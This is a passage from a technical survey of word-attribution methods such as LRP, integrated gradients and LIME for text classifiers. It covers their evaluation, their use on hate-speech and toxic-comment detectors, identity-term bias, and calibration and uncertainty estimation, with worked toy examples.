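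Murdoch and colleagues illustrate contextual decomposition with the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and two other methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Murdoch and colleagues count this as an error, partly because a linear classifier gives "favorite" a high positive weight. The 2019 comparison disputes that standard because a linear classifier ignores the context that an LSTM can use. In this phrase, "favorite" arguably contributes to the complaint, so the methods may be measuring different things.

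Scoring every phrase takes a lot of computation, because a sentence of 20 words has 210 phrases of consecutive words and contextual decomposition needs a separate pass for each. The method also did badly on the subtraction task, possibly because the gates were so close to fully open or closed that its approximation failed.

Higher-order LRP scores combinations of words by scoring walks through a graph neural network. The network links the words of a sentence and passes information along the links, one link per layer, and a walk is the route that information takes through several words. The number of walks grows quickly with the number of layers. If every word has links to itself and two others, a three-layer network has 27 walks from each word. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) therefore looks only for the most relevant ones. In one positive review, the top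 ten walks picked out "the value and respect", and in a negative one "altogether too slight". These phrases are easier to read than scattered coloured words, but they come from four example sentences, and the paper judges them largely by whether they look reasonable, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

### Faults of the deletion test

In the deletion test, a classifier trained on complete sentences might lose accuracy when several words are deleted because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because important evidence is missing. Random deletion partly controls for this, since it also produces unfamiliar inputs, but deleting some words damages a sentence more than deleting others. The 2019 comparison gave similar results whether the researchers set the words' embeddings to zero or removed the words entirely. This is mildly reassuring, although both methods produce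 broken sentences.

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, raise another objection, that words depend on one another. Deleting a word also changes what its neighbours contribute. Even in the toy classifier, deleting "thrilling" sets the unit h1 to zero, so the class score loses both the +6 from "thrilling" and the −3 that "dull" contributed through h1, and falls by only 3. Arras and colleagues had earlier seen a sign of the same effect on newsgroup posts, where deletions did more damage to networks with two- or three-word filters than to the network with one-word filters.

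As an alternative, Xiong and colleagues removed dimensions of the embeddings. They set the same embedding number to zero for every word in a text, starting with the dimensions that had the most relevance. They tested this on Yelp reviews and on a bank's reports about its customers, which a convolutional network sorted by financial risk. After they removed 150 dimensions, the network's accuracy was:

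| Texts | Random | Signed gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% |
| Negative reviews | 92.35% | 98.05% | 95.65% |
| High-risk customers | 98.79% | 100% | 89% |
| Low-risk customers | 100% | 95.18% | 6.02% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP found the relevant features better. This is clearly true for positive reviews and low-risk customers, but on negative reviews LRP did slightly worse than random removal, possibly because a two-class network defaults to one class when it has too little information. If that class is "negative", the network will still classify negative reviews correctly no matter which features are removed. Word deletion could have the same problem, which is a reason to check results for each class separately.

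Removing dimensions also gives the network strange inputs, since it wasn't trained on embeddings with half their content missing. This test also checks the scores of dimensions, but a heatmap shows only the scores of words.

In a third experiment, Xiong and colleagues took 415 consumer complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts. When they removed the 150 dimensions most relevant to the bank-account class, the network reassigned 37 of the complaints to credit reporting. When they instead chose the 150 dimensions by the difference in relevance between the two classes, it reassigned 100. This supports explaining the difference between two class scores when asking why the network chose one class over another.

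Training can make inputs with deleted words more familiar to a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a language model that learned by filling in masked tokens, with the share of masked tokens varying from none to all. The model therefore learned that a mask means there is no information at that position. The paper argues that this makes inputs with missing words normal "by construction", while methods applied after ordinary training explain a model that never learned to handle such changes.

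That is an improvement, but it requires training a model this way from the start, so it doesn't help explain an existing classifier. It also doesn't address the dependence between words. In "it isn't funny, either", a model trained to fill gaps could guess a masked "n't" from "either". Masking "n't" might then have little effect, even though the negation decides the meaning.

### Hybrid documents

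A test can avoid deletion if the researchers know in advance where the evidence should be. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) builds such a test by shuffling sentences from different texts and joining them in groups of ten. If a classifier assigns one of these hybrids to "space", the word with the highest relevance should come from a post about space. Each sentence remains intact, although the document makes no sense.

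They trained five kinds of network on newsgroup posts and five on Yelp reviews. These are the shares of hybrids in which the top word came from the right kind of text, for the convolutional networks (CNNs) and LSTMs:

| Method | Newsgroups, CNN | Newsgroups, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Yelp, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
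| Gradient times input | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| LIMSSE | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On the convolutional networks, LRP and gradient times input scored the same, as expected from the mathematics. On the LSTMs, LRP was clearly better than gradient times input, while the size of the gradient, which ranks words as sensitivity analysis does, was about as good as picking a word at random. A random word does well on Yelp because there are only two classes, and most sentences in a hybrid usually belong to the predicted one. These results agree with the deletion tests, which have different faults, so the low ranking of sensitivity analysis on recurrent networks is fairly secure.

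LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own method, did best. It classifies 3,000 random excerpts of one to six words from a text and fits a linear model to the results. But short excerpts can't show how distant words interact, and LIMSSE did badly on a second test, in which a network had to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Each method should have given its highest score to the verb's subject. When the network's prediction was correct, LRP did so in 86% to 91% of cases and LIMSSE in 62% to 67%. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right in about 66% of cases.

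In the hybrid test, the evidence for a class isn't always in the text labelled with that class, because a positive review can contain a negative sentence. Poerner and colleagues trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. The test also checks only the top-scoring word, so it can't show whether a method finds evidence against a class, which was where sensitivity analysis failed most clearly.

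Poerner and colleagues also explain why an earlier deletion test gave a different result. In that test, Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did worse than occlusion and gradient times input on a sentiment LSTM. But they treated the gates differently, so their result is evidence against the version of LRP they used, not against the signal-takes-all rule.

### Human rationales and self-explanations

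Another way to judge word scores is to compare them with the words that people mark as important, though Poerner and colleagues give a reason for caution. In the newsgroup data, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics. LRP marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator didn't. Like "henry" in the space newsgroup, the name is probably something the network had learned, so a faithful method should mark it even though the annotator didn't.

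Users can also ask a language model which words mattered to its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, to classify film-review sentences and to look for signs of forced labour in news articles. The models then listed the words that supported their answers. On English film reviews, agreement between these lists and the words people chose was mostly moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

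Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the chosen words and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to that of the alternative. LRP did consistently better than gradient times input. The models' own lists did better still, especially for the first 5% to 10% of masked tokens.

That last comparison is not quite fair to LRP. The lists were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words by searching for the ones whose masking lowered the probability most. This gave the lists the same advantage that occlusion had in the 2019 comparison. Masking the listed words in random order had a weaker effect. The models can evidently name influential words, but the experiment doesn't show that they can rank those words by influence.

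LRP often gave its highest scores to tokens with no meaning for the task, such as the marker that opens the text, or to source labels and dates in the news articles. Brandl and Eberle note that models need such markers for their internal processing, so the scores may be faithful but useless to a reader. A developer could hide these tokens in the heatmap, but the visible scores would no longer add up to the class score.

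As Brandl and Eberle masked more words in the long news articles, the probability sometimes fell sharply and then recovered. They suggest that removing an influential phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. If so, Xiong and colleagues' objection also applies to current language models.

### Using LRP to repair a classifier

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people improve a classifier. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used LRP to show people what a convolutional network's filters had learned, so that they could switch off the bad ones.

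Each network had 30 filters, each covering two, three or four words. For each filter, the researchers ran LRP on the training texts, starting from the filter's output instead of a class score. They collected the phrases that activated the filter most and displayed them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type. Ten online workers then chose the class that the phrases suggested. If the majority's choice differed from the class that the filter supported, the researchers disconnected the filter and retrained the final layer.

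They first checked whether people could judge filters this way. On Yelp reviews, switching off the ten filters that workers rated highest reduced accuracy considerably, while switching off the ten they rated lowest slightly improved it. On a set of Amazon product reviews, switching off the lowest-rated filters made the network slightly worse, so even those contained some useful information.

The clearest success came with a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. Several of its 30 filters had learned to recognise atheist posts by names such as "Keith" and "Gregg". The researchers used the workers' answers to decide which filters to switch off, and disabled about 14. Afterwards, the classifier's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same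 two subjects.

The method also reduced gender bias in a classifier that sorted short biographies into surgeons and nurses. A measure of inequality between men and women in false positives dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. The workers had kept filters for phrases like "his surgical expertise", which refer to both gender and occupation. When one annotator also switched those off, the bias fell further.

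On abusive language, however, the workers' choices made gender bias worse. The word clouds showed what the filters had learned, but people had to decide what the classifier should use. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers judged these relevant to the task. A stricter annotator switched off 18 of the 30 filters, which reduced most of the bias measures but lowered macro F1 by up to 4%.

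LRP contributed only modestly to this success. In a convolutional network with max-pooling, running LRP from a single filter mostly recovers the phrase that max-pooling selected, which a developer could look up directly. LSTMs have no such shortcut, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had less success with them. They suspect that their word clouds didn't describe the LSTM features accurately. They also note that the standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer, far too many to inspect comfortably, and suggest switching off whole attention heads instead.

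## Hate speech, toxic comments and other social-media posts

Moderators often have to tell users why they removed a post, and a heatmap of the classifier's word scores could serve as the explanation. This works only if the classifier is accurate, the highlighted words make sense to a reader, and those words led to the decision. Studies of social-media posts often provide good evidence for one of these conditions and little for the others.

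### How posts differ from reviews and news

Posts are full of slang, misspellings and invented compounds, which transformers split into pieces. A misspelling like "clownnish" might become "clown", "n" and "ish", each with its own relevance. The word's score then depends on how the relevance of the pieces is pooled, just as it depends on how relevance is pooled across embedding dimensions.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares explanation methods on posts in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Gradient times input and integrated gradients often highlighted fragments of words, which can help when the offensive part sits inside a longer word. LIME removes words from many copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. It scores whole words but often missed parts of compound slurs.

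Some words never reach the classifier, so no explanation method can highlight them. *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (Mosca, Wich and Groh, 2021) explains a tweet labelled sexist that calls an actress "a dummy". The classifier had a limited vocabulary, and "dummy" is missing from the word scores.

Emojis and sarcasm cause similar problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on Bengali hate speech and tested them on about 200 newly collected posts. BanglaBERT, a Bengali version of BERT, had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 91.4% on the usual datasets, 75.3% on the new posts, and 63.4% on implicit hate with sarcasm and emojis. Removing emojis lowered F1 from 75% to 63%, so they evidently carried information. If a developer removes them before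 classification, the heatmap can't show what information was lost.

People also disagree about the labels. One widely used set of about 25,000 tweets has 19,190 labelled "offensive" and only 1,430 labelled "hate", and a text classifier that Mosca and colleagues trained on it had an F1 of 0.154 for hate. In his earlier thesis, *Explainability of Hate Speech Detection Models* (2020), Mosca used word scores to examine this dataset and concluded that the task's design was a significant cause of the poor detection. When a heatmap highlights an obvious insult in a post that the classifier supposedly got wrong, the label may be wrong instead.

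### Toxic comments on Wikipedia

*Explaining Offensive Language Detection* (Risch, Ruff and Krestel, 2020) is one of the fuller comparisons that include LRP. It uses more than 220,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 21,384 of them labelled toxic. The classifiers are naive Bayes, which combines a probability for each word; a linear support vector machine (SVM); an LSTM; and an LSTM with attention.

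To judge the explanations, they ran the word-deletion test and also built a vector for each comment by weighting its words by relevance. They then checked how often comments with similar vectors had received the same prediction:

| Classifier | F1 for "toxic" | Explanation | Agreement of similar vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 66.75% | Word probabilities | 82.29% |
| SVM | 73.60% | LRP | 93.38% |
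| SVM | 73.60% | LIME | 93.14% |
| LSTM | 74.42% | LRP | 99.67% |
| LSTM | 74.42% | LIME | 99.48% |
| LSTM with attention | 76.43% | Attention weights | 92.04% |

The 99.67% for LRP is less impressive than it looks because, as with the newsgroup vectors, the weights probably carry the classifier's own prediction.

The heatmaps mostly looked sensible. In one toxic comment, LRP on the LSTM highlighted "fool", "ignorant" and "you". Preprocessing had shortened "killed" to "kill", so the SVM's heatmap also marked that word, although it wasn't an insult there. Naive Bayes gave high scores to rare words such as "Sarsa" and "wazir" because of how it estimates their probabilities. Attention weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in a comment is toxic, and in harmless comments they often fell on punctuation.

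Word deletion provides better evidence that the highlighted words mattered. For every classifier, deleting the four highest-scoring words changed the prediction for more than 80% of the toxic comments it had recognised. Risch and colleagues warn against concluding that the SVM's explanations were best, although they seemed to do best in this test. Each classifier was tested on the comments it had got right, and the LSTM's included more that depended on context, whose predictions are harder to change by deleting a few words. LIME has the same advantage in this test as occlusion, but it took up to 40 times as long as LRP.

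Neither method worked well on a short toxic comment that contained no swear words or other words that would be toxic alone. Only the LSTM without attention classified the comment correctly. Risch and colleagues conclude that word scores fail for implicit offence of this kind.

### A quoted insult and an intended one

Context matters even when the insult is explicit. Suppose someone posts:

"Dan called me a clown. No, Dan, you're the clown."

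The first "clown" reports an insult and the second one is meant as an insult. Consider two simple classifiers that add up a contribution from each word and subtract a constant of 1. One ignores quotation, while the other has learned that "called" makes a post less likely to be toxic. If the non-toxic class always scores 0, LRP gives these results:

| | Ignores quotation | Uses "called" |
|---|---|---|
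| "called" | 0 | −2 |
| Quoted "clown" | +2 | +2 |
| "you're" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Intended "clown" | +2 | +2 |
| Toxic class score | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "toxic" | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Probability for the first sentence alone | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Both classifiers flag the post, and both heatmaps colour the two insults equally. The scores are faithful, since each "clown" adds 2 points. But if Dan's victim had posted only the first sentence, the first classifier would have flagged them for reporting an insult.

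The heatmaps differ only in the negative score for "called". A heatmap showing only positive relevance would hide that score, and sensitivity analysis would show "called" in the same colour as the insults. A moderator could learn more by running the classifier on the first sentence alone than by studying either heatmap. Scores for phrases might also help. Ballestero Ribó, in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, uses a gradient method to score combinations of words for a BERT-based hate-speech classifier.

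### DeepHateExplainer

*DeepHateExplainer* (2020) uses an ensemble of transformers, which combines the predictions of several models, to sort Bengali posts into political, personal, geopolitical and religious hate. The dataset has 8,087 examples. The ensemble's F1 scores for the four classes were 84%, 90%, 88% and 88% in an earlier version of the paper, and 78%, 91%, 89% and 84% in the final version, from August 2021.

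The paper used sensitivity analysis and LRP to find important words, but only on a network with convolutional and LSTM layers, which was less accurate than the ensemble. The heatmaps therefore can't show why the ensemble made its decisions, even if the highlighted words look right. The two systems could easily rely on different words, particularly because transformers split words into pieces.

To test faithfulness, the paper gives one example in which it removes words in turn, and reports two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In their usual form, these are:

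- comprehensiveness = probability for the full post − probability without the highlighted words
- sufficiency = probability for the full post − probability with only the highlighted words

Suppose a classifier gives a post's label a probability of 0.90. If removing the highlighted words lowers it to 0.30, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.60. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so it is 0.05 if the probability falls to 0.85. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, but *DeepHateExplainer* treats higher sufficiency as better. If it used the standard formula, its sufficiency scores support the opposite conclusion. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) argues that measures based on masking words are generally unsuitable for comparing how interpretable different models are.

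The classification results are reasonably well supported, but the claim that the highlighted words drove them is not. Tisha and colleagues also write that DeepHateExplainer traded generalisation for interpretability, though it wasn't one of the six models they tested.

### Highlights that people agree with

Many studies have judged heatmaps of posts by appearance. *DeepHate* (2021) coloured the words of tweets by gradient saliency and suggested that moderators could use the highlighted keywords as reasons for removing content. The words looked hateful, but the paper didn't test whether they determined the classifier's decisions.

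In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) asked people to mark the words behind their own labels, which made it easier to measure how plausible an explanation looks. They found that even models that classified posts very well did not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) provide similar markings for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English samples, and also measure plausibility separately from faithfulness.

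Integrated gradients and human annotators can highlight very different words. On the HateXplain posts, *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* reports an overlap (tokens both marked divided by tokens either marked) of only 0.21 or 0.28, depending on how it turned scores into highlights. Yet removing the highlighted tokens lowered the model's confidence by 0.72 or 0.74, so the model evidently relied on tokens that people hadn't marked, or on only some of those they had. Splitting words into pieces may explain some of the low overlap, since highlighting one piece of a slur that a person marked in full lowers it.

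On the Hinglish posts, LIME agreed best with people when the study kept each method's top-scoring words, but the overlap was still low, at 0.27.

Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, tested explanations of transformer models by removing input and by asking users. Methods based on altering the text and observing the output did best, followed by gradient methods and then attention. Users said the explanations helped them understand the predictions, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

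The difference matters more when other software uses the explanation. *Explainable AI for Ethical Counter Speech Generation in Hate Speech Mitigation* (2026) uses integrated gradients and other methods to explain a hate-speech classifier, and combines the classifier with a Llama 3.1 model that writes replies to hateful posts. The model's fluent text could make a poor explanation sound authoritative.

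### Identity terms

Heatmaps have probably been most useful for showing that classifiers rely on words like "gay", "Muslim" and "black". Some reliance is reasonable, because hate speech targets groups. For example, "They are vermin" is hateful if "they" refers to people, but not if it refers to rats. The reliance becomes a problem when an identity term alone is enough for the classifier to label a post as hateful.

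*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures separately how necessary and how sufficient a word is for a prediction. It masks words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. A word is necessary to the extent that replacing it changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it preserves the prediction while other words change. An identity term can reasonably be necessary for a "hate" label, but it should never be sufficient. A single relevance score doesn't distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

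Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, found a clear case of the problem and then used the word scores to fix it. Their convolutional network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915, and integrated gradients attributed most of this to "gay". They retrained the network with an added penalty:

total loss = classification loss + λ × sum of (word score − target score)²

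The target was zero for identity terms, and λ set the strength of the penalty. The results were:

| | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of "I am gay" | 0.915 | 0.141 |
| Toxicity of "I am straight" | 0.085 | 0.144 |
| Average score of "gay" | 0.272 | 0.000 |
| Accuracy on Wikipedia comments | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| F1 on Wikipedia comments | 0.728 | 0.752 |

The drop in the word score is weak evidence because the model was trained directly to reduce it. Better evidence comes from the probabilities and from tests on artificial sentences that differed only in their identity terms. In those tests, a measure of unequal false positives between groups fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder also removed the inequality, but lowered F1 on the Wikipedia comments to 0.607. The main drawback of the penalty was that training time rose from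 one minute to 30.

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) took 25 identity words from the top features of a linear classifier and measured how strongly BERT models responded to them, using a method that masks a phrase and varies the words around it. It also tested whether the models wrongly flagged *New York Times* articles that contained such words. A classifier can reduce false positives by flagging less, and *Reproducibility Report* (2021), which repeated this work, found that models with fewer false positives on the articles were also poor at detecting hate speech.

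Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested more systematically whether word scores reveal bias. They replaced the identity term in a comment with one for another group, measured how much the probability of the predicted class changed, and checked whether the original term's score had predicted that change. The size of the gradient predicted it well on both BERT and the language model Qwen3-4B, while averaging signed derivatives did much worse. Sensitivity analysis ranks words in the same order as gradient size, so it is more useful for detecting bias than for finding evidence against a class.

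Researchers took 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mentioned race and flagged the half with the highest gradient scores for identity terms. Swapping the group named in the comment changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other. Even so, the flag had a correlation of only 0.194 with the size of the change. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its own predictions were biased worked worse, since the 86 it flagged changed less than the rest.

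Word scores did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Swapping identity terms in a validation set and measuring the change in each model's output worked better and usually took less computation. Penalising the scores of identity terms during training reduced several measures of bias with little loss of accuracy. After this training, attention weights were much worse at revealing the remaining bias, but gradient size and occlusion still worked.

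People have acted on what heatmaps showed about identity terms, sometimes successfully, but in experiments on research datasets rather than on a working moderation system.

### Who wrote the post

Some classifiers also use information about the author, which a heatmap of the post leaves out. Mosca and colleagues compared a text-only network with one that also received the vocabulary of the author's other tweets and a list of accounts connected to the author. On about 16,850 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither, the extra information raised overall F1 from 0.829 to 0.872, and F1 for sexism from 0.703 to 0.832.

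They explained both classifiers with approximate Shapley values instead of LRP, treating the tweet author's vocabulary and social network as two additional inputs. They also wrote new tweets to test for bias. The text-only classifier gave an insult to Muslims a 75% probability of being racist, with a large contribution from the word "muslims", but gave a similar insult to black people only 24%. Adding author information raised the second tweet's probability to 55%.

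That information introduced a different bias. Mosca and colleagues submitted the anti-Muslim tweet to the second network again, changing only the author. The probability of racism was 64% for a user with other racist tweets, 19% for a user with no hateful tweets and 12% for a user with sexist tweets. The text stayed the same, so the author's history caused the difference. The words made similar contributions each time, so a heatmap of the tweet would have looked much the same whether the network classified it as racist or harmless.

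## Why word scores do not say how certain the model is

A heatmap can show a moderator which words counted against a post without showing whether the classifier's confidence was 99% or 52%. Andersen, Schöner and Maalej (2020) write in *Word-Level Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box Text Classifiers using RNNs* that sensitivity analysis and LRP find relevant words, but that such techniques "do not assess the uncertainty of a prediction". They propose a method that assigns uncertainty to individual words. Their remark is true of an ordinary heatmap, but some word scores carry information about confidence. Confidence is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty.

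### Two classifiers with the same heatmap

The toy classifier's positive class score is 3·h1 − h2 = 2. Its negative class score has so far been a bare number, but it needs a formula too. Here are two possibilities:

- model A: negative class score = 0.4·h1 + 1.5·h2 = 1.9
- model B: negative class score = −5·h1 + h2 = −4

Both models predict "positive" for "thrilling" and "dull", but with very different confidence:

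| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class score | 2 | 2 |
| Negative class score | 1.9 | −4 |
| Confidence in "positive" | 0.525 | 0.998 |
| LRP, "thrilling" and "dull" | +6 and −4 | +6 and −4 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 9 and 16 | 9 and 16 |

The word scores are identical because both methods start from the positive class score and never use the weights of the negative class. Another LRP rule would change the scores in the same way for both models.

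### Explaining the difference between the scores

Explaining the positive score minus the negative score brings the other class in:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Thrilling" | +5.2 | +16 |
| "Dull" | −5.1 | −10 |
| Total | 0.1 | 6 |

These totals do determine the confidence, since with two classes

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−total))

which gives 0.525 and 0.998 again. So Andersen and colleagues' remark doesn't hold for every possible set of word scores. With more classes, however, a reader would need one total for each rival class, or 19 for the newsgroup network. The totals would also have to be complete, and many versions of LRP let constants or stabilisers absorb part of the relevance.

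When software rescales the scores for display, it discards even complete totals. Dividing by the strongest score turns model A's scores into +1 and −0.98, and model B's into +1 and −0.63. The more evenly balanced heatmap belongs to the less confident model here, but that isn't a reliable rule.

Temperature scaling shows why. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this method to correct a classifier's confidence after training. It divides all class scores by the same number T, the temperature, before softmax:

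confidence = largest value of softmax(class scores / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence but does not change which class scores highest. With T = 6, the difference between model B's class scores falls from 6 to 1, and its confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.731. The word scores for the difference become +2.67 and −1.67, which still rescale to +1 and −0.63, so the heatmap is the same at both confidence levels.

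### Explaining the probability

It might seem simpler to explain the probability directly, as Baehrens and colleagues did in 2009. With two classes, its gradient is

gradient of p = p × (1 − p) × gradient of the score difference

The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.249 in model A and 0.0025 in model B. Gradient times input then gives "thrilling" and "dull" scores of +1.30 and −1.27 in model A, but only +0.04 and −0.02 in model B. The scores shrink as the model grows more confident, because a small change to a word can hardly move a probability that is already close to 1. Small scores can also mean that the words have little influence on either class, so their size alone doesn't show how certain the model is. Rescaling the scores removes p(1 − p), since it is the same for every word.

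Integrated gradients handles the probability better. With a baseline of zero, both models start from a probability of 0.5, and the scores add up to the change from there:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Thrilling" | +1.30 | +1.33 |
| "Dull" | −1.27 | −0.83 |
| Total | 0.025 | 0.498 |

Adding the baseline's probability, 0.5, to each total recovers the confidence, but a reader would need to know that probability and have the unscaled scores. The word "thrilling" on its own looks almost the same in both models. Printing the confidence next to the heatmap is much easier.

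### Whether the confidence can be trusted

Printing the confidence helps only if it matches how often the model is right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

Guo and colleagues measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

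calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a classifier is right 80% of the time on the half of its predictions made with 95% confidence, and 60% of the time on the half made with 65% confidence, its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5 = 10 percentage points.

They found errors of 4% to 10% on most of their image and text datasets. To choose the temperature, they used labelled examples that the network hadn't trained on. The text results were:

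| Texts | Before | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Film reviews, two classes | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 6.71% | 2.56% |

Training seems to be part of the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those classifications. In one image network, the measured quality of the probabilities got worse late in training while classification error fell from 29% to 27%.

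*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) summarises earlier tests of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks that included sentiment analysis. Both were better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had examined, but their calibration still had room for improvement.

No explanation of a single text can show whether a classifier is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often its predictions are correct. A developer could run model B on straightforward reviews, where 99% of its confident predictions are right, and then on sarcastic ones, where only 60% are. "Thrilling" and "dull" would get the same scores in both settings because the weights and the text are the same.

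Calibration also differs from the ability to rank predictions by risk. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) separates the two and notes that people use confidence estimates to decide which cases to pass to a human. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the calibration but not the ranking, so a moderation team that can check only the 100 least certain posts would check the same 100 before and after scaling.

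### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A classifier's confidence can be 0.5 because the text is ambiguous or because the classifier has learned too little about similar texts. *Quantifying Uncertainties in Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xiao and Wang, 2019) illustrates the first case, data uncertainty, with a restaurant review consisting only of the word "good". The reviewer might have given three, four or five stars, and more training wouldn't reveal which. The second case, model uncertainty, is doubt about which network best describes the data, and more training examples can reduce it.

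Xiao and Wang define both with the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a label y for a given text into two parts:

variance of y = variance of the expected label + average variance of the label

Uncertainty about a text's label has two parts. Model uncertainty is large if different networks that fit the training data predict different labels for the text. Data uncertainty is the spread in possible labels that remains even if one knows which network to use.

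A single network's word scores can't measure model uncertainty. Suppose two training sets both happen to produce model B. The first contains thousands of reviews with the word "thrilling", and four more training runs on it from other random starting weights all give "positive" a probability above 0.99. The second contains only three such reviews, and four more runs on it give 0.97, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.10. Model uncertainty is much higher in the second case, but model B has the same weights in both, so LRP and every gradient method produce the same scores.

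### Monte Carlo dropout

Training many networks to see whether they agree takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less because it needs only one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally, all the units stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at random, runs the same text through the network many times, and treats each output as coming from a slightly different network.

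Andersen and colleagues calculate both kinds of uncertainty from these passes. For a single class, their formula reduces to:

- model uncertainty = average of (pᶠ − p̄)²
- data uncertainty = average of pᶠ × (1 − pᶠ)

Here pᶠ is the class's probability in pass f, and p̄ is the average over all passes. If every pass gives 0.5, model uncertainty is 0 and data uncertainty is 0.25. If half the passes give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, model uncertainty is 0.16 and data uncertainty is 0.09. The average is 0.5 in both cases. It determines only the sum of the two uncertainties, which is always p̄(1 − p̄), so the average alone can't distinguish an ambiguous text from a disagreement between passes.

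In the toy classifier, dropout can switch off h1, h2, both or neither. If each unit has an even chance of staying on, the usual procedure doubles the units that remain, to keep the average signal the same. The probabilities of "positive" are then:

| Units left on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| Only h1 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Only h2 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.500 |
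| Average | 0.513 | 0.629 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.122 | 0.166 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.127 | 0.067 |

Model B was far more confident in an ordinary pass, but its model uncertainty is higher here because its answer depends so heavily on h1. This example exaggerates the effect, since a real network has hundreds of units and losing some of them matters much less. The result also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. I would therefore treat Monte Carlo dropout as a rough estimate of how much retrained networks would disagree.

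Xiao and Wang ran a convolutional network ten times on each film or restaurant review, with dropout on, to estimate the model's uncertainty. The network also learned to predict how noisy each label was, as an estimate of uncertainty in the data. When the network predicted star ratings as numbers, accounting for both kinds of uncertainty cut the mean squared error by 13.5% to 26.4%. Most of the gain came from the dropout passes, and modelling data uncertainty alone made the predictions slightly worse. The improvement was marginal when the network chose between classes.

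### Softmax compared with dropout

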